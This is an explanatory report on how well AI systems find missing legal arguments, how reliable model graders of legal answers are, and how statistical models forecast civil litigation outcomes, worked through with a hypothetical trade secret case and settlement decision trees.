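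The all-or-nothing scoring is harsh, since a lawyer could still use an answer with one extra distinction. But the task was made easier by using small cases and supplying the whole hierarchy in the prompt. In the engineer's case, someone would first have to decide which factors the evidence supports. The study also did not test whether judges find the distinctions that CATO's rules classify as significant more persuasive than the others.

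### Why a missing argument is hard to notice

The engineer's lawyer can check a suggested argument by opening the cited decision or looking for the fact in the file, but these checks won't show her what the system left out. For example, if the company learned about the copied files more than three years before it sued, the engineer has a defence that could end the case. A system might suggest six other arguments, all accurate and well supported, and never mention the time limit. The lawyer would then have to think of the defence herself, even though she wanted the system to do that work.

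Omissions are also hard to count. The factor tests have a known total, but nobody knows how many good arguments the engineer has, so researchers can't calculate what share of them a system found without some substitute for that total. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) uses a list of the issues in a dispute, including the parties' arguments. A grader first marks whether the answer addresses each issue and then, separately, whether it reaches the right conclusion. An argument in different words gets credit if it is legally equivalent. Such a list still omits any good argument that everyone involved overlooked.

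Another method is to remove an argument from finished work and test whether a model detects the gap. *BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) did this with briefs, the written arguments that parties submit to a court. It used briefs from US Supreme Court cases argued between October 2017 and March 2024. Each heading in such a brief states a short argument, so the table of contents outlines the whole case.

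In the guided version of the test, the researchers replaced one heading with a marker and asked models to fill the gap. A model grader, o3-mini, scored the results from 1 to 5. The best models averaged 4.3, and the lawyers' own headings averaged 3.9. In the realistic version, the researchers removed a heading, renumbered the rest and left no marker. They tested only one model this way, Llama 3.1 70B, on a sample of 100 tables of contents. It correctly reported that every table was incomplete, but a program that always answered "incomplete" would have done as well, because every table in the sample had a heading missing. The model named the right level of heading in 86 cases and the right place in only 18. Its headings for those 18 averaged 2.8, compared with 4.3 when a marker showed the gap.

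Most of the difficulty, then, was in finding the gap. A lawyer who already suspects that her section on security measures is thin can get useful text from a model, but the help is less dependable if she asks what she has missed. The figure of 18 may be too low as a measure of useful advice, because a suggestion made elsewhere in the brief counted as a failure even if it would have improved the brief. The model was also an open one that newer models have long overtaken. Supreme Court briefs come from some of the most skilled advocates and deal disproportionately with constitutional and administrative law, so they may be a poor guide to a trial court motion about calibration files.

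Woo and colleagues also hid citations in the briefs and tested whether search methods could find the missing decision. The best method listed it among the first five results 31.5% of the time. They then reviewed 80 searches in which two leading methods had both failed. In more than three quarters, each method had still found at least one case on the same topic. Such a case might give a lawyer a starting point, but it might not be the one the court has to follow.

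Newer models also omit a lot when tested. For *LegalReasonBench*, a late 2026 test from the data company micro1, practising lawyers built 50 matters, split them into 122 assignments and wrote 2,236 grading criteria. The two best models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, earned about 51% of the available points. None of the eight models met every criterion for a matter in any run, and only 9% of individual assignments had no miss. All eight were better at spotting issues than at stating the governing rule or applying it to the facts. They scored 26 to 38 percentage points lower on stating the rule when they had to find the law themselves than when the file supplied it, though the two conditions used different matters. micro1 has since added scores for newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

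Meeting every criterion is hard in long work, but it matters because one miss can decide a case. An average matter in this test has about 45 criteria, so a model that met each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, would meet all of them in only about 10% of matters. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, updated in August 2026, scores the same answers with and without partial credit. Claude Opus 5 received 90.58% with partial credit and 55.29% when an answer had to contain every required element.

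*PLawBench* (2026) reviewed 200 low-scoring case analyses by AI models and found that common errors included leaving out facts that affect the legal result and failing to cite core provisions. GPT-5.2 often missed important legal grounds. Because the review covered only weak answers, it doesn't show how often models make these errors overall.

A single error rate can hide omissions, so *LegalHalluLens*, an audit method for AI systems that read contracts, reports whether a system tends to leave things out or make things up. A lawyer using a tool that tends to make things up should check what it wrote. If the tool tends to leave things out, she should make her own list before reading its answer.

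### What a model grader can miss

Many of these scores come from language models, because grading by lawyers is slow and expensive. *LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of grading on a narrow but basic task, stating a general legal rule based on a passage in a court decision. The study used 50 paragraphs from ten decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union, five well established and five recent. Two models, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3, each wrote one rule per paragraph. A final-year law student and a research assistant with a doctorate in law graded the 100 results.

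The graders first checked whether each statement had the parts a legal rule needs, and 95 did. They then scored qualities such as concision, generality and fidelity to the source on a scale of 1 to 3. Fidelity averaged 2.95 and overall quality 2.50. Rules from well-established decisions scored 2.66 overall, compared with 2.35 for recent ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The models may have seen more discussion of the older decisions in training, but the experts thought differences in how the decisions are written might explain the gap.

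GPT-OSS's grades seemed close to the experts'. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement was 0.91 with one expert and 0.93 with the other, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94 or 0.96 (the paper gives both figures). When GPT-OSS gave only an overall score, without working through the detailed criteria, its agreement fell to 0.85. Yet its scores did not differ significantly between the rules from established decisions and those from recent ones.

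High agreement is easy to get when almost every rule earns top marks. The experts' fidelity scores averaged 2.95 out of 3, so a grader that gave every rule a 3 would match them at least 95% of the time. Two other models that Xu and colleagues tried as graders gave full marks to everything. GPT-OSS was also grading its own work in half of the cases. The test was small and used rules taken from a passage the model could see, so it offers little evidence about whether a grader would notice a missing defence.

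Grading whole arguments is harder. For *LegalScope* (2026), two practising Chinese lawyers scored 280 answers to ten prompts from real cases. For individual answers, their scores correlated with the automatic ones at only 0.31, where 0 is no match and 1 is a perfect match. The correlation rose to 0.70 when the researchers averaged the scores for each model, and the equivalent figure on public exam questions was 0.95. Automatic grading may therefore be good enough for choosing between two products but not for deciding whether one memo about the engineer's case is sound. Many of the weak answers to real cases were fluent and cited plausible rules, but left out a condition, stated a rule too broadly or added facts.

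Model graders may also be worse at judging text written by other models. *BenGER* (2026), a test on German law, found that a model could replace an expert in grading answers written by people but not answers written by language models. The correlation between the model's and humans' scores for correctness of the result was 0.76 for answers by people and 0.62 for answers by language models. The study had too few human reviewers to be conclusive, but a lawyer checking an AI system's suggestions needs reliable grading of model-written text.

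Sometimes the grader notices an omission but gives it too little weight. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer to a Thai bar exam question that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive exception in the statute. One human examiner gave it 1 point for that reason, while three model graders gave it between 5.5 and 6. One of the models, Claude, noted that the missing exception was decisive but still called the reasoning acceptable. The other two human examiners gave the answer 7 and 8, so the humans disagreed more widely than the models.

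Good automatic scores can therefore give false confidence. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal chamber after preliminary tests had gone fairly well. None passed the written part, in which candidates draft a judgment. The model grader's evaluations also often differed from the official committee's.

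Using several graders reduces the influence of any one model. micro1 has three models vote on each criterion, and they were unanimous about four times in five. But the models can all make the same mistake, and their grades also depend on the reference answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of Korean answers about statutes, the model grader agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It passed some generic answers that lacked a necessary detail, such as the ministry concerned, and marked down others for being more specific than the reference. A sound argument missing from the reference could lose marks in the same way.

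## Forecasting how a case will end

Clients also want a forecast of the outcome, because a party with a sound argument can still lose and one with a weak argument may still collect a settlement. The forecast gives a probability for each way the case may end. For the engineer, it might give a 45% chance that the case settles, 35% that the company loses and 20% that the company wins.

*Predicting civil litigation outcomes and the evolution of case complexity* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts on 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. The cases date from 1996 to 2022 and include about 835,190 filings. The study covers ordinary lawsuits and counts settlement as an outcome, so it is closer to the engineer's situation than the many studies of appeals, constitutional cases and criminal trials.

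### From court filings to probabilities

Anyone building a forecast first chooses which outcomes to predict. Many studies use only two, a win or a loss for the plaintiff, and so leave out settlement, which is how most trade secret suits end. Lera and colleagues used all three.

The builder then describes the case as it stood on a given day, using only what a lawyer could have known by then. In this study, a language model answered a fixed list of questions about each filing, such as what type of dispute it involved, how much money was requested and whether the judge had ruled on a motion to dismiss. It also wrote a summary of up to 500 characters. Other software converted the summary and the full text into numerical representations of meaning, like those used in retrieval. The numbers for a case's fifth filing cover only the first five filings.

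Next, the software searches for similar cases that have already ended. Lera and colleagues retrieved the 10, 50 and 1,000 closest cases for each filing and recorded the share that plaintiffs had won. If plaintiffs had won 15 of the 50 cases closest to the engineer's, that share would be 30%. The researchers excluded any case still open when the current one began. They also recorded how the judge and the law firms had fared in similar disputes.

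A statistical model then learns how much weight to give each piece of information. This one used 98 inputs and gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the results of hundreds of short chains of yes-or-no questions, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. For each filing, it produces three probabilities that add up to 100%.

Lera and colleagues trained the model on the earlier 80% of cases. The last step was to test it on the later 20,545, which contained 143,444 filings. A random split would have made the test easier, because the model could have learned from cases decided in 2020 before forecasting one from 2015, an advantage no lawyer has.

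### Calibration and the Brier score

The usual way to score forecasts is accuracy, the share of cases in which the outcome rated most likely happens. Accuracy ignores how confident each forecast was, but a client deciding whether to risk $340,000 needs to know whether outcomes given an 80% chance happen eight times in ten.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and forecasts that are too vague to be useful. For a single yes-or-no event, it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of these values, and lower is better.

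Suppose three advisers forecast the outcomes of ten motions to dismiss, of which judges grant five. Adviser A gives every motion a 50% chance. Advisers B and C rate the same five motions as strong, and judges grant four of those and one of the others. B gives the strong motions an 80% chance and the weak ones 20%, while C gives 100% and 0%.

| Adviser | Forecasts | Accuracy | Calibrated? | Brier score |
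|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all ten | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| B | 80% for five, 20% for five | 80% | Yes | 0.16 |
| C | 100% for five, 0% for five | 80% | No | 0.20 |

B's score for the strong motions is 0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16, and B's score for the weak motions is the same. B and C have the same accuracy, even though C told two clients that an outcome was certain and was wrong both times. A is as well calibrated as B, but A's forecasts don't help in choosing between motions.

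With three outcomes, the score is the sum of the squares. If the engineer's case settles, the forecast at the start of this section scores 0.20² + 0.35² + (1 − 0.45)² = 0.465. A forecast of one third for each outcome would score 0.667.

### How predictable ordinary lawsuits are

Lera and colleagues' model predicted the right outcome for 61% of the test filings, compared with 45% for always predicting the most common outcome. It was much more accurate when it was confident. The plaintiff won 97% of the time when the model put the chance of a win above 90%, and lost 95% of the time when it put the chance of a loss above 90%. But only about one filing in twenty received a forecast this confident. Lera and colleagues report no Brier score.

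The model predicted settlement too often. It correctly identified 84% of the filings from cases that settled, but its published scores imply that only about 57% of its settlement predictions were right.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always naming the commonest outcome | 45% |
| Basic information only (type of case, parties, procedural status and so on) | 58% |
| All 98 inputs | 61% |
| All inputs, a different statistical method (random forest) | 63% |
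| All inputs, trained on some states and tested on others | 54% |

Lera and colleagues measured how much each input moved the forecasts and found that the plaintiffs' win rates in the closest earlier cases had the largest effects. This makes sense because a win rate among similar disputes already reflects the combined effects of the law, the typical evidence and the usual behaviour of judges, so the model doesn't need to estimate them separately. HYPO also reasoned from similar cases, but it could show which shared facts made a precedent relevant, whereas a win rate of 30% among 50 cases gives the engineer's lawyer no argument to make in court.

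The table shows that these inputs were less essential than their ranking suggests. Without the win rates, the text, and the records of judges and law firms, the model lost only three percentage points. The basic information probably overlaps heavily with them, since knowing that a company is suing an individual over intellectual property already helps a lot in identifying similar past cases.

Lera and colleagues sorted the filings by how spread out the three probabilities were, to find out where the extra information helped. They measured the spread by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one outcome is certain and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. The engineer's forecast of 45%, 35% and 20% has an entropy of 1.05, close to the maximum, compared with 0.39 for a forecast of 90%, 6% and 4%.

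The full model clearly beat the basic one when entropy was low, but the two were about equally accurate when it was high. Lera and colleagues suggest that some disputes are hard to predict because the law does not settle them, however much a forecaster knows. Another possible explanation is that the full model lacked the information that decides close cases, since the researchers left out exhibits, and no court filing reveals how a witness will come across or what the parties have offered each other in private. The grouping of filings may also explain the pattern, because it is based on the full model's own confidence and so favours that model when entropy is low.

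Intellectual property cases had higher entropy than most other types, and federal cases had higher entropy than state ones. Suits against an individual were somewhat easier to predict than suits against a company, but a federal trade secret case against one engineer is probably still harder to forecast than the 61% suggests, and much harder than a typical injury claim.

Entropy also rose as cases went on, even though each filing adds information. Lera and colleagues point out that easy cases tend to end early, leaving the contested ones. The pattern comes mostly from comparing different cases, so it doesn't imply that the engineer's own prospects will become less clear with time.

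### Weak points in the study

The biggest problem is deciding what counts as a loss. Court records often show a private settlement only as a voluntary dismissal, which looks like any other dismissal. Lera and colleagues coded these cases as plaintiff losses. Their data show settlements in 34% of cases and losses in 44%, but earlier research they cite found that roughly two thirds of cases settled in two federal districts. If that rate held for the whole sample, about 32 of the 44 percentage points recorded as losses would be settlements. The rate may not hold, because the sample includes state courts. Even so, a confident forecast that the company will "lose" could describe a case in which the engineer pays it $100,000 to settle.

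The same problem affects the study's finding on settlement. Recorded settlements were most common at medium entropy and rarer when a case was very predictable or very unpredictable. Lera and colleagues argue that the parties have little to negotiate when the winner is obvious, and may disagree too much about their chances when the outcome is most uncertain. But if some of the predictable "losses" were private settlements, the way cases were coded may partly explain why settlements seemed rarer in predictable cases.

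The researchers used a language model to check each document for signs of a final result, and accepted an outcome when at least 60% of the documents that disposed of the case agreed. They dropped cases without such agreement and cases with no final document. This probably removed some cases with mixed outcomes, such as a verdict for the company on one file and for the engineer on another, and so made the remaining cases easier to predict. If the language model misread a document, the error could also affect both the recorded outcome and the past win rates that the forecasts rely on.

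Accuracy is also calculated per filing, so a case with 40 filings counts 40 times as much as a case with one. Settled cases were 34% of the sample, but the published scores suggest that they supplied roughly 45% of the filings in the test. A lawyer who wants a forecast on the day the complaint arrives needs the accuracy for that day, but the 61% also includes forecasts made much later. Some of those are easy because, for example, one input records whether a filing describes the case as "pending settlement". Using that information is legitimate, since the lawyers know it too, but it raises the score without helping anyone who has to decide early.

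The model's accuracy fell to 54% when Lera and colleagues trained it on courts in one group of states and tested it on courts in another. The data end in 2022, so a user today would be applying patterns from before language models entered legal practice.

One of the four researchers, Jonathan Habshush, appears to have a commercial interest in such forecasts. The paper gives no affiliation for him, but Informa Connect, which organises a litigation finance conference, lists a speaker of the same name as the founder of Valar, a company that uses machine learning to find promising claims, predict outcomes and connect law firms with funding. The paper suggests litigation finance as one use for its high-confidence forecasts. A commercial interest does not make the results wrong, and the paper openly reports its weaker numbers, but a replication by researchers without such an interest would be useful.

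### When the answer is in the question

Some earlier studies reported high accuracy because their models' input contained part of the answer. This error, called leakage, happens when a researcher takes the "facts" of a case from the finished judgment, which the judge wrote after deciding who should win. Medvedeva and McBride criticised the field for this in *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023), and Lera and colleagues cite their work as a reason for using court filings instead.

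Kmainasi, Shahroor and Al-Ghraibah (2025) provide an extreme example in *Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?* They gave language models the facts and the court's reasons from Saudi commercial judgments and asked for the ruling. In their sample case, a claimant wanted back the money paid under a contract to import fruit. The reasons given to the model already include the court's conclusion that the defendant must pay the amount claimed and the lawyers' fees. One of the sample instructions is to "extract" the final judgment. The researchers scored the output mainly on its resemblance to the real ruling, so their results show that a model can write a ruling from the reasons for it, but not that it could have forecast the case.

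Leakage is harder to spot when researchers remove the judge's reasons and keep only the facts. A judge who has decided that the sensor company was careless will probably mention in the factual summary that every contractor had the password, while one who has decided the other way may leave that out and describe the non-disclosure agreements. A program could learn to recognise the winner from the selection of facts, but the engineer's lawyer has no such summary when she needs the forecast. Gray and colleagues also used judges' own analysis to test discovered factors, which is reasonable for comparing lists of factors but makes the scores a poor guide to how well a program can forecast.

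Vendors' claims need the same scrutiny. Pre/Dicta, for example, advertises 85% accuracy on motions to dismiss. Li explains in the ABA Journal that the product launched in 2022 and considers a judge's political affiliation as well as past rulings. A model built on data about the judge may avoid leakage from facts written by the judge, but leakage could still occur if the judge's record included the ruling being predicted or later ones. A buyer should ask whether all the training data predates every test motion.

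The buyer should also ask which motions the 85% covers and how many of them were denied. If judges deny 70% of the motions in the test, a program that always forecasts denial is right 70% of the time. Leaving out motions that a judge grants in part, which are the hardest to classify, would raise the score, as would leaving out motions on which the model was unsure. For example, a vendor could truthfully advertise Lera and colleagues' model as 97% accurate by reporting only its most confident forecasts of a plaintiff win.

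Even an honest 85% would apply only to the ruling on one motion, and the company might still refile after losing it.

### How well lawyers forecast their own cases

A forecasting tool that isn't very accurate can still be useful if lawyers are less accurate. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) collected forecasts from US lawyers who had a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer described the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the probability of achieving at least that. The researchers recruited most of the lawyers at training seminars and the rest by telephone, then called them after the trial date to learn the outcome.

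The 481 lawyers with a known result came from 44 states, and 70% of their cases were civil. On average, they estimated a 64% chance of success and succeeded 57% of the time. The table separates the lawyers by client.

| Lawyer for | Number | Average forecast | Goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 182 | 65% | 52% |
| Civil defendant | 155 | 65% | 63% |
| Prosecution | 79 | 73% | 67% |
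| Criminal defendant | 65 | 50% | 44% |

On these figures, the company's lawyer is more likely to be overoptimistic than the engineer's. Lawyers also erred in both directions, which the averages don't show. The 65 lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less forecast 27% on average but succeeded 48% of the time. Forecasts between 46% and 65% were about right. Lawyers who gave higher forecasts were overconfident, and those who were 86% to 100% sure achieved their goals only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*.

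Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues did not calculate a Brier score, but their figures imply one of roughly 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by answering "50%" every time. The most confident group of lawyers succeeded more often than the least confident, so the forecasts contained some information, but the lawyers' use of extreme numbers worsened their score more than that information improved it.

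Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as newer ones. The researchers also asked 212 of the lawyers to think of reasons they might fail before giving a forecast, and their average forecast was 64%, the same as the other lawyers'. This gives reason to doubt that an AI system's list of counterarguments would correct a lawyer's estimate, although a list from someone else might work better than one the lawyer has to invent.

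Lawyers may fail to learn because they misremember their goals. At the follow-up, 66% said they had achieved their minimum goal, but when the researchers checked the original statements, they found that only 57% had. Two thirds of those who had fallen short were pleased with the result. A firm could cheaply correct for faulty memory by writing down each forecast and scoring it when the case ends.

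The study lost 44% of the lawyers who completed the first interview, mostly because courts had postponed their trials, so the slowest cases are missing. Each lawyer also forecast only one case and chose which one.

The lawyers' 70% and the 97% from Lera and colleagues' model measure different things. The model could be confident about the easiest filings out of 143,444, including those in simple injury claims. The lawyers were forecasting whether they would meet goals they had set themselves, in cases that still seemed headed for trial, and they could change the result by working harder or accepting an offer. A fair comparison would give lawyers and a model the same cases on the same day and score both on the same outcomes.

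### Whether the lawyer or the judge changes the odds

If the choice of law firm strongly affects the result, a forecast should depend on who represents each side. *Data-driven law firm rankings to reduce information asymmetry in legal disputes* (Mojon, Mahari and Lera, 2025) ranks firms by their results in 60,540 US civil lawsuits. It treats each lawsuit as a contest between two firms and uses the Bradley–Terry model, which ranks competitors from the results of their contests. In the model's basic form, each firm has a strength, and the chance that firm A beats firm B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. A firm with a strength of 3 would have a 60% chance of beating one with a strength of 2. The researchers also adjusted for the type of case and for the advantage that defendants usually have.

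Stanford Law School's *When Reputation Isn't Enough*, the researchers' own account, reports that the rankings picked the winner about 60% of the time in tests split evenly between plaintiff and defendant wins, where guessing would get 50%. Popular lists based on reputation, size or revenue barely correlated with winning in court.

Lera and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the ranking study, later found a much smaller role for counsel. Adding the facts of the case and the records of judges and law firms raised accuracy by only three points in total, so the identity of counsel can account for only part of that gain.

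The two results are compatible. The ranking study forecasts the winner from the firms, without using the facts of the case, so a firm's record can serve as a clue to the kind of case it takes. A firm that accepts only strong claims will win often even if its lawyers are ordinary. Once a model is given the facts and the type of dispute, the firm's record adds little. The rankings also cover 54,541 firms, or about two appearances per firm if each side had one firm. For most firms, that is too few to distinguish skill from luck. The engineer could reasonably use such a ranking to question a famous firm's fees, but not to estimate how much her odds would improve if she hired a different firm.

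Article 33 of France's March 2019 justice reform law forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The ban covers the kind of judge profile that Lex Machina and Pre/Dicta sell in the United States, but it does not prohibit forecasting a French case from its facts.

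The restriction still shaped research in 2025. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) used 18,937 rulings on where children should live after their parents separate to test whether individual French appeal judges affect the result. The study replaced the judges' identities with pseudonyms to comply with French privacy law. Such research can show whether the result depends on which judge hears a case, but a parent's lawyer can't use it to look up the judge assigned to theirs.

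## Comparing settlement, motions and trial

Lawyers can turn a forecast into advice with a decision tree, a diagram of a party's options and the events that could follow each one. Every event has a probability, and every path ends in an amount of money. For each option, multiplying each amount by the probability of reaching it and adding the results gives the expected value, the average result if the party could repeat the dispute many times.

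A language model can work through the same steps. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, a 2025 blog post, describes a series of prompts that lead a model from a summary of the dispute to the possible trial outcomes, their probabilities, an expected value and finally a settlement figure. Ordinary code can do the arithmetic reliably, but choosing the branches and the numbers is difficult.

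### A $150,000 offer

Suppose the sensor company also sues the competitor that hired the engineer. It would recover $900,000 if it won at trial, and its forecast chance of winning there is 45%. The competitor will first move for summary judgment, which has a 25% chance of ending the case. The motion would cost each side $40,000, and a trial another $200,000. The competitor offers $150,000 to settle now.

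| How the case ends | Probability | Company's net result | Competitor's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge grants summary judgment | 25% | −$40,000 | $40,000 |
| Company loses at trial | 0.75 × 0.55 = 41.25% | −$240,000 | $240,000 |
| Company wins at trial | 0.75 × 0.45 = 33.75% | $660,000 | $1,140,000 |
| **Expected value** | | **$113,750** | **$493,750** |

The usual way to calculate the company's figure is to start at the end of the tree. A trial is worth 0.45 × $900,000 = $405,000 to the company, less $200,000 in costs. The company has a 75% chance of reaching trial and pays for the motion either way, so continuing is worth −$40,000 + 0.75 × ($405,000 − $200,000) = $113,750, and the $150,000 offer looks good by comparison.

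The competitor can use the tree to decide whether to file its motion. If it went straight to trial, its expected cost would be $405,000 + $200,000 = $605,000. With the motion, its expected cost is $40,000 + 0.75 × $605,000 = $493,750. The motion saves it $111,250 on average, even though it will probably fail. At these costs, any chance of success above about 7% would justify filing it.

The two expected values also show that the company has a third option, which is to refuse the $150,000 and ask for more. Under the settlement model in *AI and the law* (2024), a plaintiff should accept no less than its expected judgment minus its costs, and a defendant should pay no more than its expected judgment plus its costs. Any figure between $113,750 and $493,750 therefore leaves both sides better off than continuing. The $380,000 gap is what they would together expect to spend on the motion and the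 trial. If the company asked for $300,000, settling at that figure would still save the competitor almost $200,000. The tree does not show how the two sides will divide the gap, or whether the competitor will walk away.

This tree also leaves out settlement after the ruling, although most trade secret cases settle. If the judge denies the motion, the settlement range rises to between $205,000 and $605,000. Suppose the two sides would then agree on the midpoint, $405,000. Continuing would now be worth −$40,000 + 0.75 × $405,000 = $263,750 to the company, and $150,000 would be a poor offer. Adding a realistic branch can therefore change the recommendation even if every probability stays the same.

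Parties may fail to settle even when the range is this wide. Lera and colleagues describe George Priest and Benjamin Klein's classic 1984 theory, in which a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by enough to outweigh the savings from settling. In this example, each percentage point of trial probability is worth $6,750, so the company would have to be about 56 points more optimistic than the competitor before the range disappeared. If they disagree by less than that and still don't settle, hard bargaining over the $380,000 is a likelier reason.

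### Errors that reverse the advice

In the simple tree without later settlement, the advice depends heavily on the forecast that the company has a 45% chance of winning at trial. If the chance is 55%, continuing is worth $181,250 and the company should reject the offer. If it is 35%, continuing is worth $46,250. The recommendation changes from accepting to rejecting at about 50.4%, only 5.4 points above the forecast.

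Forecasts are often wrong by more than that. The civil plaintiffs' lawyers in Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' study were 13 points too optimistic on average. A company lawyer with the same bias would put the chance of winning at 58% instead of 45%, value the case at $201,500 and turn down an offer worth taking. Statistical forecasts are also weakest in this range. When Lera and colleagues' model gave the plaintiff a middling chance of winning, its predicted outcome was right only about half the time.

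A system therefore helps the company more by telling it to accept unless it thinks its chance of winning at trial is above 50% than by giving it only an expected value. The company's lawyer may be unable to tell 45% from 51%, but she would at least know that the decision is close.

Waiting for more information may help less than she hopes. Lera and colleagues compared cases of similar final length and found that forecasts did not become more certain on average as the record grew. A single ruling can still matter a great deal, since a denial of summary judgment would immediately raise the value of the company's case to $205,000.

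The size of the award is just as important but has been studied less. At a 45% chance of winning, an award of about $1,007,000, only 12% above the estimate, would make rejecting the offer the better choice. In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) tested how well software predicts awards by the European Court of Human Rights for suffering and other intangible harm. They used 14,575 judgments and tested on the most recent 2,897. The average award was about €11,700. The best method, a version of boosted decision trees, had an average error of about €9,900, only 10.2% lower than guessing the same typical award every time. Prompted language models, including GPT-5.4, and agents with access to earlier cases did worse than the trees.

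A few very large awards account for much of that error, and half of the best method's predictions were within about €2,300. The company's losses may also be easier to estimate than suffering, because the company has sales records. But a lawyer who enters $900,000 in a decision tree should have a reason for that figure as well as for the probability.

### What expected value leaves out

In this example, the company has a 66% chance of losing money, even though the expected value is positive. If losing $240,000 would force it to lay people off, it might sensibly accept less than $113,750. The competitor might pay more than $493,750 to avoid a one-in-three chance of a $1.14 million bill. A small company with one lawsuit can't rely on averages the way a large insurer with thousands of cases can. The company's adviser can ask it to name the smallest guaranteed payment it would prefer to continuing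 the case, and use that figure instead of the expected value.

Delay also reduces the value of a trial. If the company has to wait three years for its $900,000 and could earn 8% a year on the money, the award is worth about $714,000 today. The value of continuing falls from $113,750 to about $51,000, unless the court adds interest to the award.

Some consequences are hard to value in dollars. A public trial could expose how loosely the company guarded its files, while a quick settlement might encourage other employees to copy them. The company may also care less about money than about a court order that stops the competitor from using its calibration method. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Hones Bet-the-Company Cases Early, Scaling Back Discovery Woes* (2026), the litigator Trey Cox argues that AI can't weigh whether winning at trial is worth the damage to a commercial relationship. A program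 can include that damage if the client gives it a dollar value, but it can't work out that figure from the court file.

### Parties who turned down an offer and did worse

Parties often misjudge these decisions even without AI. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) studied 2,054 California civil cases in which settlement talks failed and a judge, jury or arbitrator decided the result. The researchers counted an error whenever a party's result was no better than the last proposal it had rejected.

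| Result compared with the rejected proposal | Share of cases | Average cost of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff did no better | 61.2% | $43,100 |
| Defendant did no better | 24.3% | $1,140,000 |
| Neither made an error | 14.5% | – |

Plaintiffs made more errors, but defendants' errors cost far more. Kiser and colleagues link this to research on how people respond to gains and losses. Plaintiffs choose between a certain gain and a gamble, which tends to make people cautious, while defendants choose between a certain loss and a gamble, and people in that position tend to take the risk.

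The published averages imply that awards exceeded the defendants' last offers by an average of about $425,000 a case, before the plaintiffs paid their lawyers, because a minority of large awards outweighed the many small or zero awards. The 61.2% therefore doesn't show that most of these plaintiffs should have settled. A reasonable decision to go to trial can also end badly. A plaintiff who rejects $100,000 for a 40% chance of $900,000, at a trial that costs $200,000, has an expected gain of $160,000 after costs. Rejecting the offer is reasonable, but it will count as an error in the 60% of trials that the plaintiff loses.

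The count of errors ignores the parties' own legal fees as well, unless the court ordered the other side to pay them. A plaintiff who spent $200,000 on a trial to beat an offer by $10,000 made no error by this definition. The count also ignores motives other than money, though these may be uncommon. In an earlier study that Kiser and colleagues cite, only three of the 735 lawyers interviewed gave a desire for vindication as the reason their case had gone to trial.

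Error rates depended more on the kind of case than on the lawyer. Plaintiffs made errors in 81% of medical malpractice cases and 44% of contract cases. The researchers left lawyers' experience, firm size and law school rank out of the statistical models they selected, because none of these improved the predictions enough.

Kiser and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to disputes that settled, which are the great majority. This limitation matters most for their finding on formal settlement offers under section 998 of California's Code of Civil Procedure. A party that refuses such an offer and then does worse at trial may have to pay some of the other side's costs. Plaintiffs made errors in 83.1% of cases when only the defendant had made a formal offer, compared with 61.3% when neither side had. Defendants made errors in 46.3% of cases when only the plaintiff had made a formal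 offer, compared with 22.4% when neither side had.

The researchers suspect that the threatened penalty provokes the other side into taking risks. Parties may also make formal offers to opponents who are already being unreasonable. Kiser and colleagues reply that the law aims to encourage reasonable behaviour in reckless and rational opponents alike, but that doesn't establish whether opponents became unreasonable before or after the offer. The data also exclude cases that settled because of a formal offer.

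### Why a tactic's success rate can mislead

The same difficulty affects analytics products that report how often parties win after using a particular tactic. Suppose that plaintiffs win 60% of strong cases and 20% of weak ones, and that a certain motion has no effect on either. Lawyers file it in 80% of strong cases and 20% of weak ones, perhaps because clients with strong cases will pay for more work. With 100 cases of each kind, the results are:

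| | Strong cases | Weak cases | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion filed | 80 | 20 | 48 + 4 = 52 | 52% |
| No motion | 20 | 80 | 12 + 16 = 28 | 28% |

The motion appears to add 24 percentage points, although it has no effect. A program that learned from these records could correctly raise its forecast after seeing the motion, because the motion is a sign of a strong case, but advising a client with a weak case to file one would be a mistake. Comparing strong cases only with other strong cases would remove the error, but court records don't label which cases are strong, and lawyers know things about their cases that aren't in the file.

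Researchers can identify a causal effect when something unrelated to the strength of a case determines which ruling it gets. Many courts assign judges at random, so if some judges grant summary judgment much more often than others, similar cases will get different rulings by chance. A researcher can estimate how a ruling affects later settlements by comparing all the cases assigned to judges who grant summary judgment more often with all those assigned to judges who grant it less often. The comparison fails if the judges also differ in other relevant ways, for example if those who grant many motions also press the parties harder to settle. It also measures only the effect of a ruling, not the effect of filing the motion.

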